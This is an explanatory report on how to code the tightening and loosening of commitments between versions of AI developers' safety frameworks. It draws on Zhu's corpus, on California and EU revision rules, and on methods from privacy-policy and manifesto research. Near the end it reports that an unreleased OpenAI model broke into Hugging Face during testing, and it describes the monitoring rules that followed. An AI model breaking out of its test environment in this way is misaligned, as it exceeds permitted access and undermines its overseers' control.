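# Codebooks for scoring changes between versions of AI safety frameworks

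## Safety frameworks, their revisions and what a codebook does

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit the risk that its most capable models cause a catastrophe. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Developers write these policies themselves and revise them as they see fit, and one revision can alter dozens of promises.

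A codebook is a written set of rules for comparing two versions of an AI safety framework and labelling each change. The label is "tightening" if a commitment now binds the developer more, "loosening" if it binds the developer less, and "neutral" if its requirements have stayed the same. Social scientists have long used codebooks to turn texts into data that a second reader can check, but hardly anyone has applied one to safety frameworks.

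### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that recur across the frameworks. These elements fall into five groups.

Capability thresholds describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without further protection. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers state in their frameworks when they will run evaluations, and some also promise to draw out the model's full ability, which a less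 thorough test can miss. Safeguards include security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model) and limits on what users can get from a model after release.

The fourth group, consequences, covers what the developer must do if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Meta's 2025 framework committed the company to stop developing a model that reached the framework's "critical" risk threshold if Meta could not mitigate the risk. The last group, governance provisions, specifies who decides, who checks the decision and how the policy may change.

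Frameworks differ in what they include. In December 2025, METR found measures against misuse, some form of accountability and an update policy in all twelve published frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Frameworks also differ in how firmly they commit developers to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. Changing "will" to "may" can therefore matter as much as deleting a paragraph.

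### Who publishes frameworks, and how they report revisions

Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

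The fullest record of how these documents have changed is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a preprint (a paper released before peer review) dated September 2026 by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. He traced 710 instances of a commitment across twelve version pairs (a version pair is two consecutive versions of one framework) from seven developers, and checked how many of the material changes a reader could have learned of from the developer's own account. Most of the changes to existing commitments were loosenings, and the accounts left many of them out. The paper includes its codebook, apparently the only complete one in print for documents of this kind. Its labels need more caution than its list of versions, because Zhu was the only human coder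 and language models carried out the reliability checks, whereas anyone can compare the dates and files with the archived copies.

Zhu sorts developers' accounts of their revisions into four forms. A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion. An itemised account, such as OpenAI's 2025 change log of twelve numbered entries, lists individual changes. A narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in an announcement post. In the fourth form, the developer gives no account. The table covers the seven developers with more than one labelled version in Zhu's corpus, which runs to July 2026.

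| Developer | Labelled versions | First | Latest | Accounts of the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023 | July 2026 | 5 redline, 2 itemised, 1 narrative |
| xAI | 5 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 4 none |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024 | April 2026 | 2 narrative, 1 itemised |
| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023 | April 2025 | 1 itemised |
| Meta | 2 | February 2025 | April 2026 | 1 itemised |
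| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 1 itemised |
| Naver | 2 | June 2024 | July 2026 | 1 narrative |

The pace is very uneven. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while sixteen months separate OpenAI's two. Anthropic is also the only developer to publish redlines, though it did not redline its largest revision, from version 2.2 to version 3.0. (Zhu's prose speaks of seven Anthropic revisions; the paper's own list of version pairs has eight.)

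The length of an account of changes is a poor guide to its detail. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to some 14,000 words and contained three distinct items, by Zhu's count. Microsoft's 2026 change log had six items in 291 words. One of them mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The framework had promised a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months, but a reader of the log would learn only that the interval had changed.

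### Rubrics, redlines and codebooks

Three ways of examining a framework are easy to confuse, and the Microsoft clause helps to separate them.

A rubric measures a framework's level, meaning how good it is on a given date. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each criterion one of seven scores between 0% and 100%, then took a weighted average to get the total. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%. They kept the method fixed so that others could track a developer's score from one version to the next.

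Subtracting one score from another is still a rough way to measure what a revision changed. The middle scores on the scale are 25%, 50% and 75%, so a clause can be weakened slightly without its score changing. In the total, a gain on one criterion can cancel a loss on another. A change to something outside the 65 criteria does not affect the score, which was one of Zhu's reasons for rejecting a rubric as the measure of change. METR's checklist is even coarser because it records only whether an element is present, so Microsoft's framework would pass on "update policy" with either interval.

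A redline, by contrast, would show the change from "six" to "twelve" along with every corrected comma and renumbered heading, and the reader would have to work out which edits matter. Zhu found fifteen marked passages in Anthropic's redline of the revision from version 3.0 to version 3.1. Six were editorial, and the other nine amounted to five material changes. Reorganisation makes a redline harder to interpret, since a paragraph that has only moved can appear as one deletion and one insertion. The advantage of redlines is that anyone can produce one without the developer's help, by running comparison software on any two files with readable text.

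A coder using a codebook would give the Microsoft clause a single label, loosening, and give the corrected commas none. The coder would not judge whether a yearly discussion is enough. A developer could tighten every clause of a poor framework and still score badly on a rubric, or loosen a good one and still score higher than its competitors. Readers therefore cannot use a count of loosenings to rank developers by safety, or a table of rubric scores to find out who has weakened earlier promises.

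An expert who read both versions closely might produce the same labels without a codebook, but written rules let a second person label the same texts and let the two trace any disagreement to a particular rule or passage. However, a label discards most of what a good reader would have said about the clause. In a simple count, the loss of a promise to pause development counts the same as a longer interval between internal discussions.

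### The steps of coding

Coding a revision takes six steps, and the order matters.

1. The coder fixes the versions. This means establishing which texts the developer has published, saving a dated copy of each and pairing every version with the one directly before it. In the Microsoft case the pair is the framework of February 2025 and that of February 2026.
2. The coder divides the earlier text into units of analysis, the pieces that will each receive one label. Zhu's unit is the commitment, a statement that binds the developer to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Microsoft's promise of a regular discussion is one such unit.
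3. For each unit the coder looks for a counterpart, the passage in the later version that governs the same matter, wherever it now stands. A commitment without a counterpart counts as removed, unless it survives in a companion document, and a later commitment with no predecessor counts as added.
4. The coder decides whether the difference between the two passages is material, that is, whether it alters what the commitment requires. Zhu's test has six dimensions, among them scope and strength of obligation. Rewording at the same force fails the test and makes the unit neutral.
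5. If the change is material, the coder labels its direction. Twelve months in place of six is a loosening, because Microsoft now has to hold the discussion half as often.
6. A second coder labels the same units, or a sample of them, without seeing the first set of labels. The coders measure how far they agree and settle the disputed labels by going back to the texts, a step known as adjudication.

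Mistakes in the early steps affect the final count. If the coder fails to match a reworded commitment with its counterpart at the third step, the coder will count it as one removal and one addition, which makes the revision look more drastic than it was. If the coder misses a version, two revisions are counted as one, and a commitment that the developer dropped in that version and restored in the next appears unchanged.

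The rules also need to be final before anyone relies on the labels. Otherwise the coder can adjust the rules, knowingly or not, until the results look right. A first attempt nearly always exposes gaps. Zhu's first pass used a draft codebook and raised six questions that the draft did not settle. Zhu answered them in a second version, froze it on 3 September 2026, and re-read every row the clarifications affected. That was a reasonable repair, although recoding everything under the final rules would have been cleaner. Zhu later had a language model do this three times as a check.

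### Revision duties in California and the European Union

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only its reputation. Two sets of rules have changed that, and both cover revisions to frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties and the criteria for updating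 the framework.

Section 22757.12(b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes "a material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching one's own framework at $1 million per violation, but add that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Because the law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, a developer that loosens a clause also reduces its legal obligations. This is the strongest practical reason to know the direction of each change.

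The statute does not define "material modification" of a framework. Its definitions use similar words only for changes to a model, in the rule on how to count training compute. The developer therefore judges first whether it owes a justification. A codebook cannot settle whether a framework has been materially modified because, as Zhu notes, a coder assesses single commitments while the statute concerns the framework as a whole. But a list of labelled changes would give a regulator specific changes to ask about. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 and found no published account of the revision. Whether xAI owed a justification depends on whether it was a large frontier developer and on how a court or the state's Attorney General would interpret "material modification".

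The European rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ* a signatory may withdraw at any time. The relevant chapter, available in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 1.3, signatories give each framework update a version number, the date of the change and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". They also assess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Under Measure 1.4, they give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these providers, access to the unredacted framework and its updates within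 five business days of approving them internally.

The European duty is broader than California's, since it applies to every update and requires developers to explain how the text changed as well as why. However, a developer could satisfy the Code without publishing its changelog, because Measure 10.2 calls for publication of a summarised framework only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California requires developers to publish their justification, but they may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

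Neither text requires a developer to list its changes one by one or to state whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. Zhu proposes requiring both. Microsoft's line about how often it updates its framework would arguably meet the European wording as it stands, because it gives both how ("adjusting") and why ("regulatory obligations") the change was made. The new twelve-month interval is also the longest that either set of rules allows between reviews.

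## Establishing which versions exist: lessons from archives of privacy policies

A version of a safety framework is the exact text that a developer presents as its framework until it replaces that text with a different one. Developers number or date most of their frameworks, but some versions have no label of their own, so a coder who relies on labels will miss some changes.

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025 and by 28 March had replaced it with a differently worded file under the same label. Zhu lists seven differences between the two files and judges two of them material. Meta had deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of scope, so models that match the frontier without exceeding it fell outside the framework. It had also reworded the condition for withholding a model from release to refer to "a threat scenario" instead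 of "a catastrophic outcome". Two readers citing version 1.1 could therefore disagree about which models it covered because they had different files.

The replacement also complicates the comparison with Meta's version 2, which followed in April 2026. The March file directly precedes version 2, but the passage that Zhu quotes as the earlier text still reads "a catastrophic outcome", so he seems to have used the February file. If so, his labels for the 2026 revision may include changes that Meta had made a year earlier.

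Version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of a revision. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind made 32 material changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework and 27 between 3.0 and 3.1, although the numbering makes the second revision look minor. Titles can also mislead. Meta and xAI have both renamed their frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework", which has the same title as Microsoft's safety framework but is a companion document about legal requirements. OpenAI's safety framework is still the Preparedness Framework.

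### How researchers recover old privacy policies

Researchers who study website privacy policies have faced this problem on a far larger scale. They wanted to know how the policies had changed over two decades, and in particular how the GDPR, the European data protection law that took effect in May 2018, had affected them. Their main source was the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. Open Terms Archive and the Platform Governance Archive also collect successive versions of online platforms' terms.

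The largest of these studies is *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020). The researchers started with every website that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular between 2009 and 2019. For each English-language site, their crawler took one archived homepage per half-year, looked for a link to a privacy policy, and downloaded the policy's archived copy from the same half-year. Software then stripped out menus, headers and footers. Many of the 1,292,420 remaining documents were not privacy policies, so the researchers labelled a sample by hand and used it to train a classifier, which rejected 17% of the documents. Before analysing the rest, they removed policies belonging to companies that had bought expired domains, and kept only one copy where several sites shared a policy address.

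Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, built a separate corpus with fewer sites and more frequent copies. Most of the archived copies were duplicates. Wagner downloaded 1,068,683 documents, which contained 120,265 different texts, and about half of those remained after Wagner removed non-English, very short and irrelevant pages. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, wanted only two versions of each policy, one from before the GDPR and one from after it.

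| Study | Texts | Period | Copies taken | What counts as an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues | 1,071,488 policies from over 130,000 sites | 1997–2019 | one per half-year | similarity to the previous copy of 95% or less |
| Wagner | 56,416 different texts from 2,181 sites | 1996–2021 | up to one per month | a change in at least one sentence |
| Linden and colleagues | 6,278 policies, two versions each | 2016–2019 | up to one per month, then a choice of two | similarity of 95% or less |

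Privacy policies often move to new addresses, which makes old versions harder to find. *PolicyLR* (2024) looked for the 2017 policies of popular apps, found that several of the current addresses had not existed then, and had to trace the old policies by hand from archived homepages. To follow such moves, Wagner checked each site's landing page at regular intervals, monthly for the later years, to see where the policy link pointed.

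Changes are hard to date because an archived copy proves only that a text was online on the day it was copied. If the old wording last appears in March and the new wording first appears in June, the change happened between those copies. Amos and colleagues therefore left a policy out of their update rates whenever the copy from the preceding half-year was missing. Linden and colleagues looked for the month nearest to May 2018 in which a policy had changed significantly, took a stable text from before that month as the "before" version, and used the most recent copy as the "after" version. Their comparison omitted any versions in between, which does little harm in a study of one law's overall effect.

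The number of updates found also depends on how an update is defined. The 95% rule uses a similarity score based on how many characters would have to be edited to turn one text into the other. It filters out corrected commas and small remnants of page layout, but also any short edit that changes an obligation. Wagner's one-sentence rule is much more sensitive. Under that rule, roughly 20% of sites updated their policy in any given month between 2005 and 2017, rising to more than 40% in mid-2018. Some of those changes are probably trivial. The increase in revisions around the GDPR was large enough to show clearly under both rules.

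### What these studies could measure about direction

Most of the automatic measures describe the text but don't measure whether it binds the company more or less. Amos and colleagues found that the median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019 and became harder to read. They also tracked the share of policies containing particular phrases, and the shares for "may include" and "may collect" were among those that rose most. They took this as a hint of growing ambiguity and left the question for later work. A rising share cannot show whether a particular company replaced "will" with "may" in an existing promise or added a new sentence containing "may".

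Word counts also can't distinguish a denial from an admission, because both contain the same words. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023), which reuses the corpus of Amos and colleagues to study the kinds of personal data that policies mention, removed sentences containing negations during data cleaning. Wagner went beyond word counts and trained classifiers on 115 policies annotated by legal experts to label each passage by topic and by details such as the type of data collected. These labels show which practices policies describe more often than before, but they don't show how a particular clause differs from its earlier version.

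Linden and colleagues came closest to measuring direction. They used Polisis, a system that automatically labels passages of a privacy policy, and wrote seven queries based on a checklist from the UK's data protection regulator. Each query checks whether a policy contains at least one passage that meets a requirement. They counted the requirement as "worsened" if only the old version had such a passage and "improved" if only the new version did. For example, OnlyFans's pre-GDPR policy promised to notify users of material changes to how it treated their data, but the later policy had no similar statement. On average, 15.1% of policies in the EU set improved on a requirement and 10.3% worsened.

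The automatic labels were fairly reliable. On a test of 15 policies, Polisis and human experts gave different answers to 21% of the compliance queries, while the experts disagreed with each other on 19%. The larger problem for a codebook is that each answer is yes or no. The *New York Times* added a promise of at least 30 days' notice before significant changes to its use of personal data. If it had later cut the notice period to seven days, the policy would still have passed the query, and the researchers would have recorded no change.

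They also measured how specific policies were, which is useful to know but differs from how strong the obligations are. In the EU set, 25.2% of policies became more specific on average and 22.7% became less specific. For most of the queries, the score is the share of relevant passages that give details, so a company can lower its score by adding one vague clause without changing any earlier sentence. A company that describes more precisely the extra data it now collects would raise its score.

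### Building a corpus of safety frameworks

Zhu's corpus applies the archival part of this work to AI developers. Before downloading anything, he listed each developer's versions, using first its framework pages and version histories, then its announcements, and then the Internet Archive's record of copies. He used third-party trackers to find candidates but never as the only evidence for a version, and he never inferred a version from a gap in the numbering. This last rule is sensible because Meta's earliest version in the corpus is 1.1, and nothing in the record shows that Meta published a 1.0.

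The resulting list contains 52 documents, of which 43 are framework files and nine are companion documents. The framework files consist of 31 labelled versions, nine files that replaced another file under the same label, and three additional Korean-language files from Naver. Thirteen of the 43 came from the Internet Archive, including the original February text of Meta's version 1.1.

Each retrieved file has a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. Anyone who downloads a framework can compute its hash and compare it with Zhu's list, and a match means that the two files are identical. A mismatch says only that something differs, and the other eight replaced files show how trivial the difference can be:

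- Anthropic added a link to the changelog in version 2.0, and in version 2.1 a line vanished from the table of contents overnight.
- Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 twice, once to correct the spelling of a contributor's surname and once to add a page recording a corrected link.
- Microsoft repaired broken text such as "thresh" for "threshold".
- OpenAI changed some punctuation in version 2 and removed a duplicated passage.
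- xAI deleted "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter.
- Magic updated the benchmark scores of other models that it cited in support of one of its thresholds.

Zhu judged none of these changes material. He writes in the main text that two of the nine replacements were material, but in his table both material differences are in Meta's file. The check is still worth doing when only one replacement in nine is material, because Meta's change affected the scope of the entire framework and the label did not show it.

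Extracting plain text from a PDF can introduce errors. In the April 2025 file of OpenAI's framework, a passage about "value alignment" appears twice in the extracted text because the PDF contains an invisible second layer. A coder who compared only the extracted texts could record the loss of a commitment when OpenAI had merely cleaned up the file. Extraction can also miss a real change, such as Google DeepMind's corrected link, because the extracted text does not show where the link leads. When a difference looks odd, the coder should open both original files.

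Web pages are noisier still. ConductAtlas (2026), a monitoring service that logs changes to companies' policies, reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework on 6 July 2026. The log shows a new hash and two modified sentences: one had lost the page's title line, and the other had gained the word "Loading…" next to the share button. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity and described it as formatting, but a count of "sentences modified" would still include it. The service was also comparing the eight-sentence announcement that links to the framework, so OpenAI could have rewritten the framework itself without affecting the comparison.

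### Where the transfer fails

The automatic methods depend on privacy policies being numerous, fairly short and similar to one another. But frameworks are few and long, and developers sometimes reorganise them completely.

In a corpus of a million policies, errors in a few thousand barely change the averages. Zhu's corpus has only nineteen pairs of consecutive labelled versions, and just one pair for each of four developers, so a single missing or misidentified file can distort all the corpus's evidence about a company. Nineteen pairs are also too few to train a classifier on the scale that Wagner and Linden and colleagues relied on, but one person can open all 43 files and check every change between consecutive versions.

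The 95% rule works badly at this length. In a 10,000-word framework, a developer could rewrite roughly 500 words without triggering the rule, and Meta's deletion of "most advanced" and "match or" removed only four. At the other extreme, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its policy as "a comprehensive rewrite". A similarity score for that revision would show that much of the text had changed, but not which commitments had survived.

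Sampling at fixed intervals fails for a different reason, which is that it can skip versions. Under the half-yearly rule of Amos and colleagues, a researcher would take the copy of Anthropic's policy nearest to 31 March 2026, probably version 3.0, and then the copy nearest to 30 September, probably version 3.4, missing the three versions in between. Monthly copies would not be enough for xAI, which published two drafts ten days apart in February 2025. A framework corpus has to include every version, so it is better to start from the developer's own list and check it against the archive than to sample archive copies on a schedule.

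Even the developer's list needs that test. Anthropic's version page gives the same dates as Zhu for versions 1.0 to 3.3, but it does not list the replacement files for 2.0 and 2.1. Its dates are also when versions took effect, which may differ from when the public could first read them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic internally released an update to a related policy on reporting breaches of the framework, then posted it in late March. A coder should therefore record the effective date and the earliest archived copy separately.

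### The versions on record in September 2026

The table lists the labelled versions in Zhu's corpus, which he closed in early September 2026.

| Developer | Latest version | Earlier versions | Labels with a replaced file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | none | none |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 2.0, 2.1 |
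| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | none | none |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | none | none |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 2.0 (twice) |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy 1.0, July 2024 | none | 1.0 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (3 February 2025) | 1.1 |
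| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | version 1 (8 February 2025) | version 1 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework 2.0, 7 July 2026 | 2024 version (17 June 2024) | none |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, February 2025 | none | none |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Beta (18 December 2023) | 2 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 | Risk Management Framework drafts (10 and 20 February 2025), final (20 August 2025); renamed framework (30 December 2025) | August 2025 |

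The OpenAI row is the most likely to go out of date. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and another model, Astra, may have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. A coder can count the rewrite as a new version, and pair it with the April 2025 text, only once OpenAI has published it.

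The announcement also contained rules that were already in force. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and since 7 August it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. If the next framework includes these rules, a comparison of the two texts will show them as new on the day of publication, although OpenAI had adopted them earlier. Keeping a dated copy of such announcements with the framework files would let the coder record the earlier adoption.

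Copies matter because developers also withdraw documents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected his files, the portal offered only the latest one. Readers can see Anthropic's description of the earlier changes, but without the texts they cannot check it or code the revisions themselves.

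## Choosing the unit to be coded

The coder has to choose the unit of analysis, which can be a sentence, a clause, a commitment, a whole section, or a topic fixed in advance. This choice affects every later count. For example, the share of changes that loosened the framework depends on what counts as one change.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for four things: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The revised promise covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The developer has dropped two tests, kept two and added one.

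| Unit | Units to label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | one mixed change |
| Item in the list | 5 | two loosenings, one tightening, two neutral |
| Section on evaluations | 1 | depends on what else changed in the section |
| Fixed topic ("Does the developer test for dangerous capabilities?") | 1 | no change |

The revision is the same in every row. A coder who works by item would report that two of the three changes were loosenings. A coder who works by sentence would report one mixed change. Under Zhu's rule for mixed changes, that change counts as a loosening in the totals, so the share of loosenings rises to 100%.

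Item coding records the most detail, but it gives long lists a lot of weight. In one example from Zhu's codebook, a revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Coding by item counts this as three removals, while coding by commitment counts it as one loosening. One loosening seems the better description, because the developer made a single change when it stopped telling readers which bodies decide.

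### Quasi-sentences and natural sentences

Political scientists had to choose a unit to code long before AI safety frameworks existed. The Manifesto Project has collected and coded political parties' election programmes since 1979. Its coders divide each programme into "quasi-sentences" and assign each to one of 56 policy categories, to measure how much of the programme the party devotes to each subject.

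*Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) defines a quasi-sentence as the expression of one political idea or issue. The sentence "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two. The coder finds them by repeating the subject or the verb until each idea has its own sentence. A quasi-sentence may be long, but it never extends past a full stop.

Volkens also explains how to count the items in a list. In one example, a party announces new initiatives in international policy and then names six measures, such as banning chemical weapons and increasing aid to developing countries. The passage contains seven quasi-sentences, one for the announcement and one for each measure, whether it is written as bullet points or running prose. Three of the measures concern disarmament, but they are separate units because they are different policies. By the same reasoning, the four tests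 in the promise above would be four units even though all are evaluations.

Coders can divide the same text differently. *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) quotes an Australian party's sentence about "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The project's coder treated it as one unit about the environment, but another coder could reasonably have made it two, with the first about productivity. An extract from a British programme of 1999 contained 83 ordinary sentences and, by the official count, 112 quasi-sentences. Krippendorff (2021) argues that agreement on where units begin and end needs to be measured separately from agreement on labels.

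Däubler and colleagues proposed using natural sentences, which a computer can find from punctuation, provided the measured political content stays much the same. To check this, they took programmes that the project's coders had already divided into 8,481 quasi-sentences and recorded which natural sentence each belonged to. They concluded that natural sentences were valid units. According to *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025), however, quasi-sentences remain prevalent, although existing language software finds sentences rather than the boundaries of statements.

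The case for natural sentences is much weaker for revisions of safety frameworks. Däubler and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the researcher is coding to get a total for the whole text and so isn't interested in differences between single units. A few miscoded sentences hardly affect a party's position on a left–right scale. But a reader of a revised framework often wants to know about one unit, for example whether the developer still tests for deception.

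The number of natural sentences also depends on layout. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011) sets out the study's rules. A sentence ends at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and every bullet point counts as a sentence. Under these rules, the passage on international policy has seven sentences with bullet points and two without. A developer that turned such a list into a paragraph would remove five units without changing any promise.

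Quasi-sentences avoid that problem but create another. In the Manifesto Project, a linking sentence such as "To this end, we envisage several measures" counts as a full unit and takes the category of the passage around it. This makes sense for measuring emphasis, since a party that writes three sentences about farmers has given them more space than one that writes two. In a safety framework, a linking sentence contains no requirement that could be tightened or loosened, so including it would only add neutral units.

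In *Analyzing Manifestos in their Electoral Context*, Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues describe an Austrian project that divides texts more finely still. Its coders expand each sentence into the shortest complete sentences it contains, then make one unit for each verbal phrase. One sentence from the Austrian People's Party yields six statements, including separate ones for "opportunities in learning" and "opportunities in education". This method would divide a safety framework too finely. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results" as part of a planned audit, and a coder using the method would have to split that phrase into two units. Anthropic would almost certainly change both together, so one decision would count twice.

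### Parsing a commitment with the Institutional Grammar

Another approach keeps the commitment whole and records its parts. In 1995, Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a syntax for statements that guide people's behaviour. It has five components:

- the actor to whom the statement applies (which they call the "attributes");
- the deontic, a word that obliges, forbids or permits;
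- the aim, meaning the action or outcome;
- the conditions under which the statement applies;
- the sanction for not complying (the "or else").

A statement with all five components is a rule. Without the sanction it is a norm, and without both the sanction and the deontic it is a shared strategy, which describes what people do but places no duty on them. *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* first applied the grammar to legislation, coding two US laws.

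The grammar works well on Anthropic's former promise to pause training. In version 2.2, that promise concerned models that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. Zhu pairs it with a passage in version 3.0 about what Anthropic will do if it is ahead of its competitors.

| Component | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
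| Deontic | will | will |
| Aim | pause training of the model | delay AI development and deployment |
| Conditions | The model in training is at least as capable as one that requires the ASL-3 Security Standard. The pause lasts until Anthropic has implemented the standard and established that it is sufficient. | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
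| Sanction | none | none |

Anthropic loosened the conditions of this commitment between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Under version 2.2, it could resume training only after it had put the required security in place, whereas under version 3.0 a competitor's progress is enough to end the delay. The aim arguably became broader, since it now covers deployment as well as training. A coder who looked only for weaker verbs would miss the looser conditions, because Anthropic used "will" in both versions.

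The other components fit frameworks less well. The deontic has only three values (obliged, forbidden and permitted), which leaves no obvious place for "we aim to" or "we intend to". Yet a codebook should catch changes such as replacing "will" with "aim to".

Present-tense statements are harder to classify. The latest version of xAI's framework contains the words "xAI applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk". This wording has no deontic, so the grammar would class it as a shared strategy, which carries no obligation. Zhu ranks present-tense practices as the strongest commitments, equal to "must", arguing that policy documents use the present tense for standing commitments. His reading seems right for a document meant to tell outsiders what to expect. A developer could still object that it had only described its current practice, so a codebook needs an explicit rule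 for present-tense statements.

Recording sanctions rarely helps to detect a change. Promises in frameworks seldom come with a penalty, which would make most of them norms. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) argues that one can always assume an "or else", except for routine behaviour, and California now provides one for large developers, who can be fined for breaching their own frameworks. But that penalty applies to the whole document, so recording it for each clause would add the same entry to every row.

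A full parse is also a lot of work. Zhu traced 69 commitments from Anthropic's version 2.2, so parsing the earlier text alone would take 345 entries. The grammar is probably most useful for disputed clauses, where two coders using it have to say which part of the promise they think has changed.

### The inclusion rule and some awkward sentences

Coders need a rule for recognising commitments before they can compare them. Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if it meets two conditions. First, the developer must be the grammatical subject, referred to as "we", "our", the company's name or a named internal role. Second, the sentence must contain a commitment verb or a modal verb, or describe a practice in the present tense. His list of verbs ranges from "will", "must" and "commit" to "may", "could" and "consider". Conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") count, but descriptions of the risks,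 definitions, other parties' obligations and reports of past evaluations do not.

The rule is easy to apply to most sentences. In one version of Anthropic's policy, for example, "We will delete model weights" is a commitment and "This group of capabilities could pose serious risks" is a description. But several passages that Zhu coded as loosenings do not satisfy the rule as he wrote it.

| Passage in the framework | Why it fails the rule | What changed |
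|---|---|---|
| "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming" | The subject is the safety case | "will" became "may", and only "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind's threshold for AI progress accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | It is a definition | The figure and the dates disappeared |
| Naver's "LLMs should be subject to periodic reviews" | The subject is LLMs, and "should" is not on the list | Evaluations before and after launch replaced the regular reviews |
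| OpenAI's footnote that models distilled from a model below its High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures | The subject is the models | The exemption was new |

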